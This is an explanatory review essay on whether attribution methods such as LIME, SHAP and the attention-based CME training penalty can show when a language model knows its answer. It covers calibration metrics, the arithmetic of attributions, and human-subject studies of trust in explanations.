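# Using explanations to tell when a model knows its answer, and the limits of the approach

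## What it means for a model to know its answer, and what an explanation shows

A language model answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. This process produces both true answers and fluent false ones, called hallucinations, which are rarely recognizable from their wording. Users therefore need another way to tell which answers to trust. One candidate is an explanation of the output, which identifies the parts of the input, or the steps inside the model, that produced the answer. Since 2022, several research groups have proposed using such explanations as evidence of whether a model knows its answer. Whether this can work depends on what it means for a model to know something and on what the explanation methods compute.

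### Knowing, being confident and being right

Suppose three language models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" An informed model has learned from its training text that the capital is Canberra. A guessing model has learned the names of a few Australian cities but nothing about which one is the capital. A misinformed model has learned the common mistake that the capital is Sydney.

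| Model | Answer | Probability it gives the answer | Right? | Knows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Canberra | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Guessing | Canberra | 30% | Yes | No |
| Misinformed | Sydney | 95% | No | No |

Counting right answers does not distinguish the informed model from the guessing one. Confidence, which here means the probability a model gives to its own answer, separates those two, but it is highest for the misinformed model. A model knows the answer when it has information that leads it to the right answer, and only the informed model does.

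*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) paired each prompt with two hidden versions of the facts that the model had no way to tell apart, so an answer given without evidence would be right in one version and wrong in the other. Of 64 cases that called for evidence, 21 ended in an unsupported answer, ten of them wrong and eleven right by accident. The near-even split comes from the design, so it does not estimate how often luck helps in ordinary use. The result does show that accuracy scores count an unsupported answer that happens to be right the same as a supported one.

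Philosophers have long refused to call a lucky guess knowledge, though they disagree about why. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Crispin Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, because a belief must cohere with other beliefs. As they present him, Robert Nozick objects that a guess lacks justification. In their version of Nozick's definition, a model knows a true statement if it holds the statement with high confidence and its inference is at least partly interpretable, which makes an explanation part of what knowledge requires. The 105 people who answered their survey disagreed about whether current language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among the computer scientists 31% said no and 34% said yes.

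*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of the answer to a question as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. For example, two phrasings of "Canberra" and three wrong cities make six pairs, and a model that orders five of them correctly gets 0.83. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers to predict whether an answer is right. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, the probe ranked answers better than any output-based score, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the probe put the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts, so a model can evidently hold information that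 never appears in its output.

That adds a case the three models above leave out, in which a model holds the right answer but gives a wrong one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test for this by asking again with different wording, instructions or sampling settings. If some variation brings out the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. When their instructions did not invite the models to admit uncertainty, 62% of the errors they labelled were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. However, the test is lenient, and some of the recovered answers may be luck, because the question behind a typical semantic illusion was answered correctly under only 17% of 30 paraphrases for one model and 13% for the other.

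*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) and *HACK* (2025) both document cases in which models have the correct information but still give a wrong answer with high certainty. Missing knowledge is therefore not the only cause of confident errors.

### Measuring how well confidence tracks correctness

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

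ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here n is the number of predictions and nₖ is the number in group k. For example, a model might make ten predictions. Four have a confidence of 90%, and three of those are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points. The other six have a confidence of 60%, and three are right, so the gap is 10 points. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12.

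A low ECE does not mean that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 60%, its ECE would be zero, since six of the ten are right, but the confidence would not show which four were wrong. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, make the same point with a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every input. If half the cases are positive, it is perfectly calibrated but useless. They add that a stated 70% applies to the whole set of inputs that receive 70%, and a user rarely knows what is in that set.

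The ordering of the scores matters more for deciding which answers to use. In selective prediction, a model answers only when a score clears a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the coverage curve plots accuracy against coverage as the threshold moves. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the example answers four questions and gets 75% of them right, compared with 60% when it answers everything. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with a perfect ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. In the example, a perfect ordering would give no errors up to a coverage of 60%.

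AUROC summarises the ordering as the probability that a score marks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten predictions contain 24 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. Confidence ranks nine of these pairs correctly, reverses three and ties on twelve, giving an AUROC of 0.625. Relabelling the 90% answers as 75% and the 60% answers as 50% would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot find, more generally, that merely rescaling confidence does little for selective prediction, because it rarely changes the ranking. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, use "calibrating" differently, to mean predicting whether each answer is right or wrong.

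In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), models' hedging was a weak guide to whether their answers were right. The study put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key reference removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

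Asking a model directly whether it can answer works better in some models, but these judgements can become less reliable even as the model learns more. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the models' yes-or-no judgements fell in six. In the worst case, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose by 12 points while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance.

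AUROC has a blind spot of its own, since lucky guesses count as right answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the consequence for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance c of hitting the right option. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c)/(1 − c). A score that recognised knowledge perfectly would place every known answer above every wrong one, but between a lucky and an unlucky guess it could only toss a coin. Its AUROC could not exceed

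K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, Google's Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 38.6%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew 18.1% of the answers, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling for a perfect measure of its knowledge was 0.735. The score under test, agreement between repeated samples, reached 0.605. The know-or-guess assumption is crude, because a model may rule out two options and guess between the others. Still, the same limit applies to explanations and confidence scores, so a method that detected knowledge without error would look mediocre on a test where many right answers were lucky guesses.

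### What LIME and SHAP compute

An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which finds these scores without access to the model's internals. Say a model rates the review "a slow but charming film" as positive. LIME proceeds as follows.

1. It makes many copies of the review, each with a random selection of words masked.
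2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "positive".
3. It weights the copies by their closeness to the original review.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities, with one coefficient per word. The coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, zᵢ is 1 if word i is present in a copy and 0 if it is masked, and f(z) is the model's output on that copy. The linear model is

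g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

and the method picks the coefficients φ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. If masking "charming" pulls the probability down sharply whatever other words remain, "charming" receives a large positive coefficient.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses the same linear form and takes its coefficients from game theory. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output with no information about the input, and adds the words one at a time. A word's attribution is the change it makes to the output, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Suppose a model's probability of "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1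 for "not good". Adding "good" first raises the output by 0.4, and adding it after "not" lowers it by 0.3, so its attribution is +0.05. For "not", the changes are −0.1 and −0.8, which average to −0.45. The base value and attributions add up exactly to the model's output for "not good", since 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.45 = 0.1.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this averaging gives linear attributions with three properties: the numbers sum to the output, absent parts get zero, and a part's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb and does not guarantee these properties. For instance, a fit that weights the four outputs above equally gives the same two coefficients but a starting value of 0.675, so its total for "not good" is 0.275, while the model's output is 0.1. SHAP can also be computed as a weighted linear fit, with high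 weights for copies that keep nearly all the words or hardly any, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof assumes a rule for assigning an output to every subset of the input, and that the choice of rule affects the result. For text, the rule must specify whether a missing word is replaced by a mask symbol, left as a gap, or averaged over words that might have stood there. A small attribution is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a word hardly matters or that its large effects in opposite directions have cancelled out. In the "not good" example, "good" gets an attribution close to zero, yet deleting it from the phrase moves the output from 0.1 to 0.4.

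Other kinds of explanation look inside the model or consist of text it writes. Gradient-based attributions measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. Attention weights are numbers that set how much each position in the text draws on every other position in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Internal features are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a familiar name. Written explanations are reasons the model generates in ordinary language.

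### From trusting a prediction to detecting knowledge

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME for human readers. In their example, a model predicts flu, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) observed that people look at the important words to decide whether a model is trustworthy, and reasoned that the explanation should also hold information about when the model knows its answer. When a model recognises a telling pattern, the words involved should have high attributions for the predicted label. When no word has a high attribution for any label, the model should not be very confident. They built a training method on this intuition and tested it by ECE.

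In the arXiv version of their abstract, Li and colleagues write that explanations "can tell" when a model may or may not know, while the version published at the EMNLP conference in December 2022 has the weaker "may tell". The weaker wording is justified because the conclusion about knowledge rests on an intuition about confidence. A misinformed model relying on a misleading word would also show strong attributions.

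Spelled out, the argument from explanations to knowledge has four steps.

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model did, whether or not it sounds sensible. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only that LIME match the model in the neighbourhood of one input, and they concede that where the model is highly non-linear even there, no faithful linear explanation may exist. Li and colleagues likewise name the reliability of explanation methods as a limit of their own work.

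2. What the model does differs when it knows and when it does not. This is plausible for the guessing model, which has nothing to retrieve. It is much less obvious for the misinformed one, which may arrive at "Sydney" by the same internal route that takes the informed model to "Canberra". A perfectly faithful explanation would then look the same in both cases.

3. A person or a program can read the difference on new inputs. A pattern that holds on one set of questions may not carry over to another, and it may even reverse. Althoubi fitted a combination of six confidence scores to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that can run with or without a written chain of reasoning. With reasoning off, a higher probability for the answer counted towards its being right; with reasoning on, in the very same model, it counted against.

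4. Reading the explanation tells more than the model's own confidence does. Confidence costs almost nothing to obtain, so an explanation that merely reproduces it adds expense and no information. For selective prediction the explanation has to change the order in which answers are accepted. There is some reason to think that the inside of a model has more to offer than its output. Gekhman and colleagues' probe outranked every output-based score, and Kim and colleagues found that, of the uncertainty signals they compared, those read from internal states detected confabulations best and those read from the wording detected them worst. But a probe returns a score and gives no account of how the model reached its answer, so these results support the use of internal information more directly than they support the use of explanations.

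## How people use feature importance to judge a prediction

Li and colleagues compare their method with people who judge a prediction by its important words. The comparison supports the method only if people do this well. When shown an explanation, they should accept right predictions more often than wrong ones, which researchers call calibrated trust or appropriate reliance. An explanation fails this test if it makes people accept every prediction more readily or doubt every prediction. The usual failure is over-reliance, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong.

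### Finding a flawed model

The best-known evidence for the comparison comes from the 2016 paper on LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

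They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but misclassified a wolf in a picture without snow and a husky in a picture with snow. At first, ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations, which marked the parts of each image that contributed to the prediction, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

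A larger experiment used two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied partly on clues specific to the collection of posts, such as author names. It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, a cleaned version, reached 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on new pages. Groups of 100 crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations from both and were good at choosing the better classifier.

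Both experiments asked people about a model as a whole. A flaw like the reliance on snow recurs across many explanations, and people can recognise it from general knowledge, because they know the background doesn't change what the animal is. But recognising the flaw doesn't show whether a single prediction is right, because a bad reason often leads to a right answer. A student who rejected every "wolf" prediction that rested on snow would have rejected the correctly identified wolves along with the one misidentified husky. A model can also be wrong about a particular case while relying on features that anyone would consider relevant.

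Ribeiro and colleagues tested trust in single predictions, but with simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulation assumed that users knew which features to distrust. LIME did better than the alternatives, so it can expose a prediction's dependence on features already known to be untrustworthy. But the test does not show that people can pick out wrong predictions, because a wrong prediction could still count as trustworthy.

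### Whether trust follows the model's confidence

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether people can use feature importance to judge a prediction. They reasoned, as Li and colleagues later did, that a model with low confidence might produce weak attributions, which would warn the user.

Participants predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight of the person's attributes, including age, occupation and marital status, and next to each one the share of people with that value who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they completed 40 cases. In each case they made their own prediction, received information from the AI, and chose whose answer to submit. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two cents for a wrong one.

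Zhang and colleagues drew the cases evenly from five bands of AI confidence between 50% and 100%. On these cases, the AI was right 75% of the time and the participants, working alone, were right 65% of the time. The small gap matters because when an AI is far better than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice more often also makes them more accurate, so researchers cannot tell good judgement from compliance.

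The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether they saw the AI's confidence, whether they saw its prediction before deciding, and whether the AI had access to marital status. Participants who were shown the AI's confidence read a sentence stating how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. For groups that did not see the prediction, they counted how often participants let the AI decide.

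Participants who did not see the AI's confidence switched to its prediction at about the same rate whether it was nearly certain or close to guessing. Those who saw it switched clearly more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. The model's confidence was well calibrated, so participants who trusted it more when it was confident also tended to trust it more when it was correct. Final accuracy still did not improve, because the cases in which the AI was unsure were also hard for people, and the answers of participants who overruled it were no better.

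The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a SHAP chart, in which orange bars showed attributes that pushed the prediction towards a high income and blue bars showed those that pushed it towards a low one. Zhang and colleagues compared the nine participants in this experiment with two groups of nine from the first, one that had seen confidence and one that had seen only the prediction. Participants with the chart switched no more than those with the prediction alone (p = .66), and their rate of switching stayed flat across the five confidence bands. Participants who saw the confidence figure switched significantly more than both other groups. Final accuracy was lowest with the chart, but it did not differ significantly between the three groups.

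Zhang and colleagues suggest why, though they label the suggestion as speculation. The bars do contain the model's confidence, because the contributions add up to its output. To read it off, a user would have to sum all the bars and see how far the total leans one way. People without training in machine learning may instead check whether the top features look sensible. Two invented cases show the difference, with the attributions in units of probability:

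| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Married | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Education | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| All other attributes | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Probability of a high income | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The model predicts a high income for both people, mainly because each is married. That is a sensible reason in the census data, and it is equally sensible for Person B, about whom the model is almost undecided. A user who checks only the longest bar will trust the two predictions equally. In the experiment, marital status was the most important feature in the explanations of some low-confidence predictions, so an explanation can look sensible without being informative about the particular case.

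With nine people in each group, only a large effect could reach significance, so p = .66 is weak evidence that the chart has no effect. That test also compares the overall amount of switching, while the more relevant finding, that switching did not rise with confidence, rests on a flat line drawn from nine people. Zhang and colleagues recruited those nine separately, so random assignment did not balance them against the other groups. But the confidence figure produced a clear effect in a group of the same size. The safest reading is that this chart helped much less than a plain number would have, though SHAP might still offer a small benefit, or a larger one with a better design.

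Showing people a plain confidence score doesn't always help either. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier study in which confidence scores hardly affected trust, and another in which class probabilities brought no significant improvement and sometimes made people more sceptical. Nizri and colleagues' own experiments, on rain forecasts and loan approvals, varied how well the displayed probabilities were calibrated. For the rain forecasts, recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but participants did not report trusting the system more. Their decisions followed the predictions more closely only when the researchers also adjusted the numbers for the way people misjudge probabilities, for instance by displaying an 80% probability as 90% if people tend to read 90% as 80%.

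### Highlighted words and image regions

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each version of the experiment had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each. A simple word-based classifier was 87% accurate, while unaided people were 51.1% accurate, no better than chance. A heatmap shaded the ten words in each review that the classifier gave the most weight.

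The heatmap improved people's accuracy only slightly when they saw it without the classifier's prediction. Their accuracy was 61.9% with the prediction alone and 72.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. Telling people that the classifier was 87% accurate worked about as well as the heatmap, at 74.6%. The classifier was so much more accurate than the participants that following it more often was bound to help them, so the gain with the heatmap is not necessarily a success for explanations. Participants with the heatmap followed the classifier's prediction 78.7% of the time. When Lai and Tan shaded words at random, participants still followed it 73.4% of the time, significantly more than with no heatmap. Much of the added trust therefore came from the presence of shading, though the real heatmap increased it further.

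Researchers disagree about whether the added trust went to the right predictions. Lai and Tan report that people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in all five versions that included a verdict, and conclude that people can tell them apart to some extent. The difference was statistically significant in only two versions, and the one with the real heatmap was not among them. Zhang and colleagues read the same results as an indiscriminate rise in trust, and the published averages fit their reading better. Participants with the heatmap followed the classifier 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. If the classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, they must have followed about 79% of its right predictions and 74% of its wrong ones. Used as a score for separating right predictions from wrong ones, their decisions would have an AUROC of about 0.53, which is hardly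 better than guessing.

Results for images are similar. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), nearly 1,000 participants judged four explanation methods for image classifiers. Two of the methods highlight regions of an image, and two match its regions to typical examples from the training set. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to choose the right one. To keep participants from relying on what they already knew, the researchers hid the class names and used bird species that non-experts find hard to tell apart.

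Participants chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations gave people some useful information, but far too little to rely on. Participants still liked the explanations, and wanted a model without them to be between 6.2 and 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it.

People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how much it helps them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), 32 students predicted what a model would do, sometimes on a new input and sometimes on an altered version of an input they had just seen explained. The model was right on half of the examples, so students could not succeed by simply giving the true answer. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on a table of personal data (p = .014), but by only about one point on film reviews. Only one of the other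 four methods clearly helped, and only on altered inputs. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would then get the model's behaviour right. Most of the estimated effects have margins of error of roughly nine points or more either way, so Hase and Bansal may have missed some real benefits.

An explanation can fail to show what a prediction depends on. In one example, a model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words, all with tiny weights. Changing three of those words turned the rating negative, which a reader would not have expected from the weights.

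Predicting a model's answer and judging whether it is correct are separate tasks. Someone who perfectly understood the misinformed model from the previous section would predict that it answers "Sydney", but would still need to know that the capital is Canberra to see that the answer is wrong. Good explanations could therefore make a model more predictable without helping anyone catch its errors.

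*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and larger study, tested whether people improve with practice. It showed 418 people in the UK the output of a skin-cancer classifier on 15 images each. Each image came with a melanoma score, a reliability score that was low when the image was unlike the training data, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. Participants could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Warning them beforehand that small changes such as blurring or rotation could alter the predictions had some effect on their ratings of individual cases, but showing them examples of good or bad predictions had none.

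Because everyone saw the same display, the study cannot isolate the effect of the pixel map. It does show that the map and two numerical scores together were not enough for people to learn, over a short session, when to trust the classifier. Participants' ratings of trust were also strongly correlated with their estimates of accuracy, at 0.87 or more. People may decide how far to trust a prediction only by guessing whether it is right.

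### Explanations in ordinary language

Users of language models rarely see bars or heatmaps, and usually have to judge from the text alone whether the model knows what it is talking about. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers summed up the study as showing "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

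The 301 participants read three language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first set of experiments, the answers included the models' ordinary explanations. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 on the same kinds of question. Participants also clearly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

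Further experiments varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and that more than "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only a phrase about certainty. The extra text raised their trust in both right and wrong answers, and did not help them tell the two apart. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference between these scores.

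Wording that matched the model's internal confidence did help. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only the judgements in which the wording matched, and both the overestimation and the gap in AUROC shrank. As with the confidence figure in the income task, participants were better at judging when to trust the model but did not make better decisions. They were no more accurate on the multiple-choice questions than before, because most of them lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. Across all the experiments, when participants gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

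The results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* come from models that are now several generations old, but the weakness lies with the readers as much as with the models. In a newer experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people used an AI's predictions to make decisions about census and student data. They followed the AI more often when a neutral written explanation came with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone (p = .03). The most persuasively written explanations did not make them follow it more often still, possibly because participants found them unconvincing. Readers are evidently not persuaded by every explanation, but following an AI more often helps only if the additional predictions they follow are correct.

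### When explanations helped

The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says its field falsely assumes that explanations calibrate trust. It cites an experiment in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" without evaluating the content of each one. But the earlier studies reviewed in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had mixed results. Several found that explanations increase reliance whether or not the AI is right, while others found less over-reliance and better decisions.

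Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain the difference in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the risk of accepting its mistakes. Earlier experiments mostly used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task unaided. For example, to check an explanation of an answer about a passage, a reader has to read the passage. It is then reasonable to accept the answer without checking, so the explanation has no effect.

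They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance compared with the prediction alone, in line with the earlier findings. On harder mazes they did, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer paid more. People who fail to scrutinise explanations may therefore still be able to do so.

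A cruder way to make people scrutinise an AI is to force them to think before they see its explanation, for instance by making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss a study in which this reduced reliance on both wrong and right predictions. The delay made people less willing to rely on the AI in general, so it was no better at helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones than a heatmap that makes them more trusting in general.

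*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot whose claims carried citations linking to the analytic steps and results behind them. Compared with no explanation, the citations led participants to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate, which most of the displays discussed so far did not do. Showing participants the program code behind a claim worked less well for incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read.

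In the successful cases, people can inspect the maze or the analytic result, so the explanation directs them to evidence they can use to check the answer. The husky experiment worked in a similar way, since anyone could see the snow and knew that it did not make an animal a wolf. An attribution for an income prediction doesn't allow this kind of check, because learning that the model relied on marital status does not tell anyone what this particular person earned.

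In the maze and chatbot experiments, where explanations worked best, people used them to verify answers. They did not infer from the character of an explanation whether the model knew the answer, which is what Li and colleagues' comparison requires. Explanations that help people verify answers are valuable in practice, but these experiments do not support the comparison.

### What people miss and a program might find

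People look at which features mattered most to a prediction and adjust their trust in it accordingly, but there is little evidence that they judge individual predictions well. They seem to judge by whether the reasons are plausible, and wrong answers come with plausible reasons almost as often as right ones do.

A program might still succeed where people failed with the same attributions. It can use every bar in a chart, including the small ones that people skip, and it can learn from thousands of past predictions which patterns went with errors, even if those patterns make no sense to anyone. In the income task, a program could easily have added up the bars to get the model's confidence, which the participants showed no sign of using.

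The sum of the features' contributions, however, would only give the model's own probability. Any further signal would have to come from the makeup of that sum, such as which features contributed and how strongly they pushed the prediction in opposite directions. It would also have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones given with the same confidence. None of these experiments with people can show whether such a pattern exists.

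## Whether weak attributions mean an unsure model

Li and colleagues' method relies on the claim that when a model is unsure, no word counts strongly for any answer, so the attributions are weak. Simple arithmetic is enough to check part of this claim for SHAP.

### What the contributions add up to

SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output minus the base value, as in the "not good" example. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Suppose a model rates three-word reviews as positive or negative, with a base value of 0.50.

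| Review | Contributions | Sum | Probability of "positive" | Total size, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30, +0.15, −0.05 | +0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | +0.03, +0.04, −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| C | +0.45, −0.45, +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The model is confident about review A, where the attributions are fairly strong, and unsure about review B, where they are weak, which fits the intuition. Review C is an exception because it contains strong evidence for both answers, as "brilliant, unbearable stuff" might, and the two sides cancel out. The model is exactly as unsure about C as about B, but C has the largest attributions of the three. Someone who read strong attributions as confidence would trust the prediction for C most.

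Weak attributions guarantee that the output is close to the base value, because the two differ by the sum of the attributions, which cannot be larger than their total size. But the base value is the model's average prediction, which may be far from 50%. If a fraud detector gives payments an average fraud probability of 2%, a payment with no notable features will also get about 2%. The detector is then about 98% confident that the payment is legitimate, even though the attributions are close to zero. Weak attributions therefore indicate an unsure model only when the base value is near 50%.

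The sum of the contributions therefore adds nothing to the model's confidence, so any new information must come from how the contributions are spread. Reviews B and C have the same probability but very different spreads. Testing whether predictions like C are wrong more often than predictions like B would require a record of a real model's right and wrong answers.

### How CME uses attributions in training

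Li and colleagues' method, CME, adds a penalty to the ordinary training of a text classifier. It takes its attributions from attention weights, although researchers dispute how much these explain. Li and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found attention scaled by gradients more faithful than other attributions, and because training can adjust them directly.

1. Run the model on a small batch of training examples and note which ones it gets wrong.
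2. For each example, take the attention weights from the start of the text to every word, in the last layer but one.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly. The result is the word's attribution.
4. Drop the minus signs and apply softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1.
5. Compute the length of the list of shares, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, and multiply it by the model's confidence. This gives the example's score.
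6. Compare each wrong example in the batch with each right one. Whenever the wrong example has the higher score, add the square of the difference to the penalty.

In symbols, with s for the list of shares and c for the confidence, the score of an example is

t(x) = ‖s‖ × c

and training minimises

L = L_classify + λ × Σ max(0, t(wrong) − t(right))²

where L_classify is the usual training loss, the sum runs over the pairs in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

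For example, suppose a batch has one wrong and one right example. The wrong one has a length of 0.60 and a confidence of 90%, which gives a score of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The right one has a length of 0.50 and a confidence of 80%, which gives 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. The difference is 0.14, so the penalty is 0.14² = 0.0196. Training then adjusts the model to lower the wrong example's score or raise the right one's. The penalty is zero once the right example scores at least as high as the wrong one.

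Li and colleagues tried four values of λ and chose 0.05 for one model and 1.0 for the other, because these gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on development data. The method uses attributions only during training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

### What the score measures

Li and colleagues describe the penalty as comparing the magnitude of attributions, but softmax removes most of the information about magnitude. If four words each have an attribution of 0.01, softmax gives each a share of 0.25, and the length is 0.5. The shares and length are the same if each attribution is 5. The length measures how concentrated the attributions are. It rises only when some words stand out from the others, and it reaches 1 when a single word has the entire share.

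Dropping the signs removes more information, since evidence against an answer then counts the same as evidence for it. For example, applying the same steps to the SHAP contributions of the three reviews gives lengths of 0.580 for A, 0.577 for B and 0.586 for C, so C has the highest length despite its conflicting evidence. Multiplying these lengths by confidence gives scores of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.32, which are almost exactly proportional to confidence.

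The lengths differ so little because softmax turns small numbers into nearly equal ones. With three words, the length can't fall below 0.577, and all three reviews are close to this minimum. CME's attributions may often be small too, since attention weights add up to at most 1 and each word usually gets a small part of that. Unless the gradients are large, the score then depends almost entirely on the model's confidence, and the penalty mainly discourages confidence in wrong answers.

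One of Li and colleagues' tests suggests that the attributions still contribute something. They trained versions of the model on pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the version whose score used confidence alone generally had a higher ECE than the others. Replacing the scaled attention with plain attention also increased the error. The test covered only one model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how much the attributions matter elsewhere.

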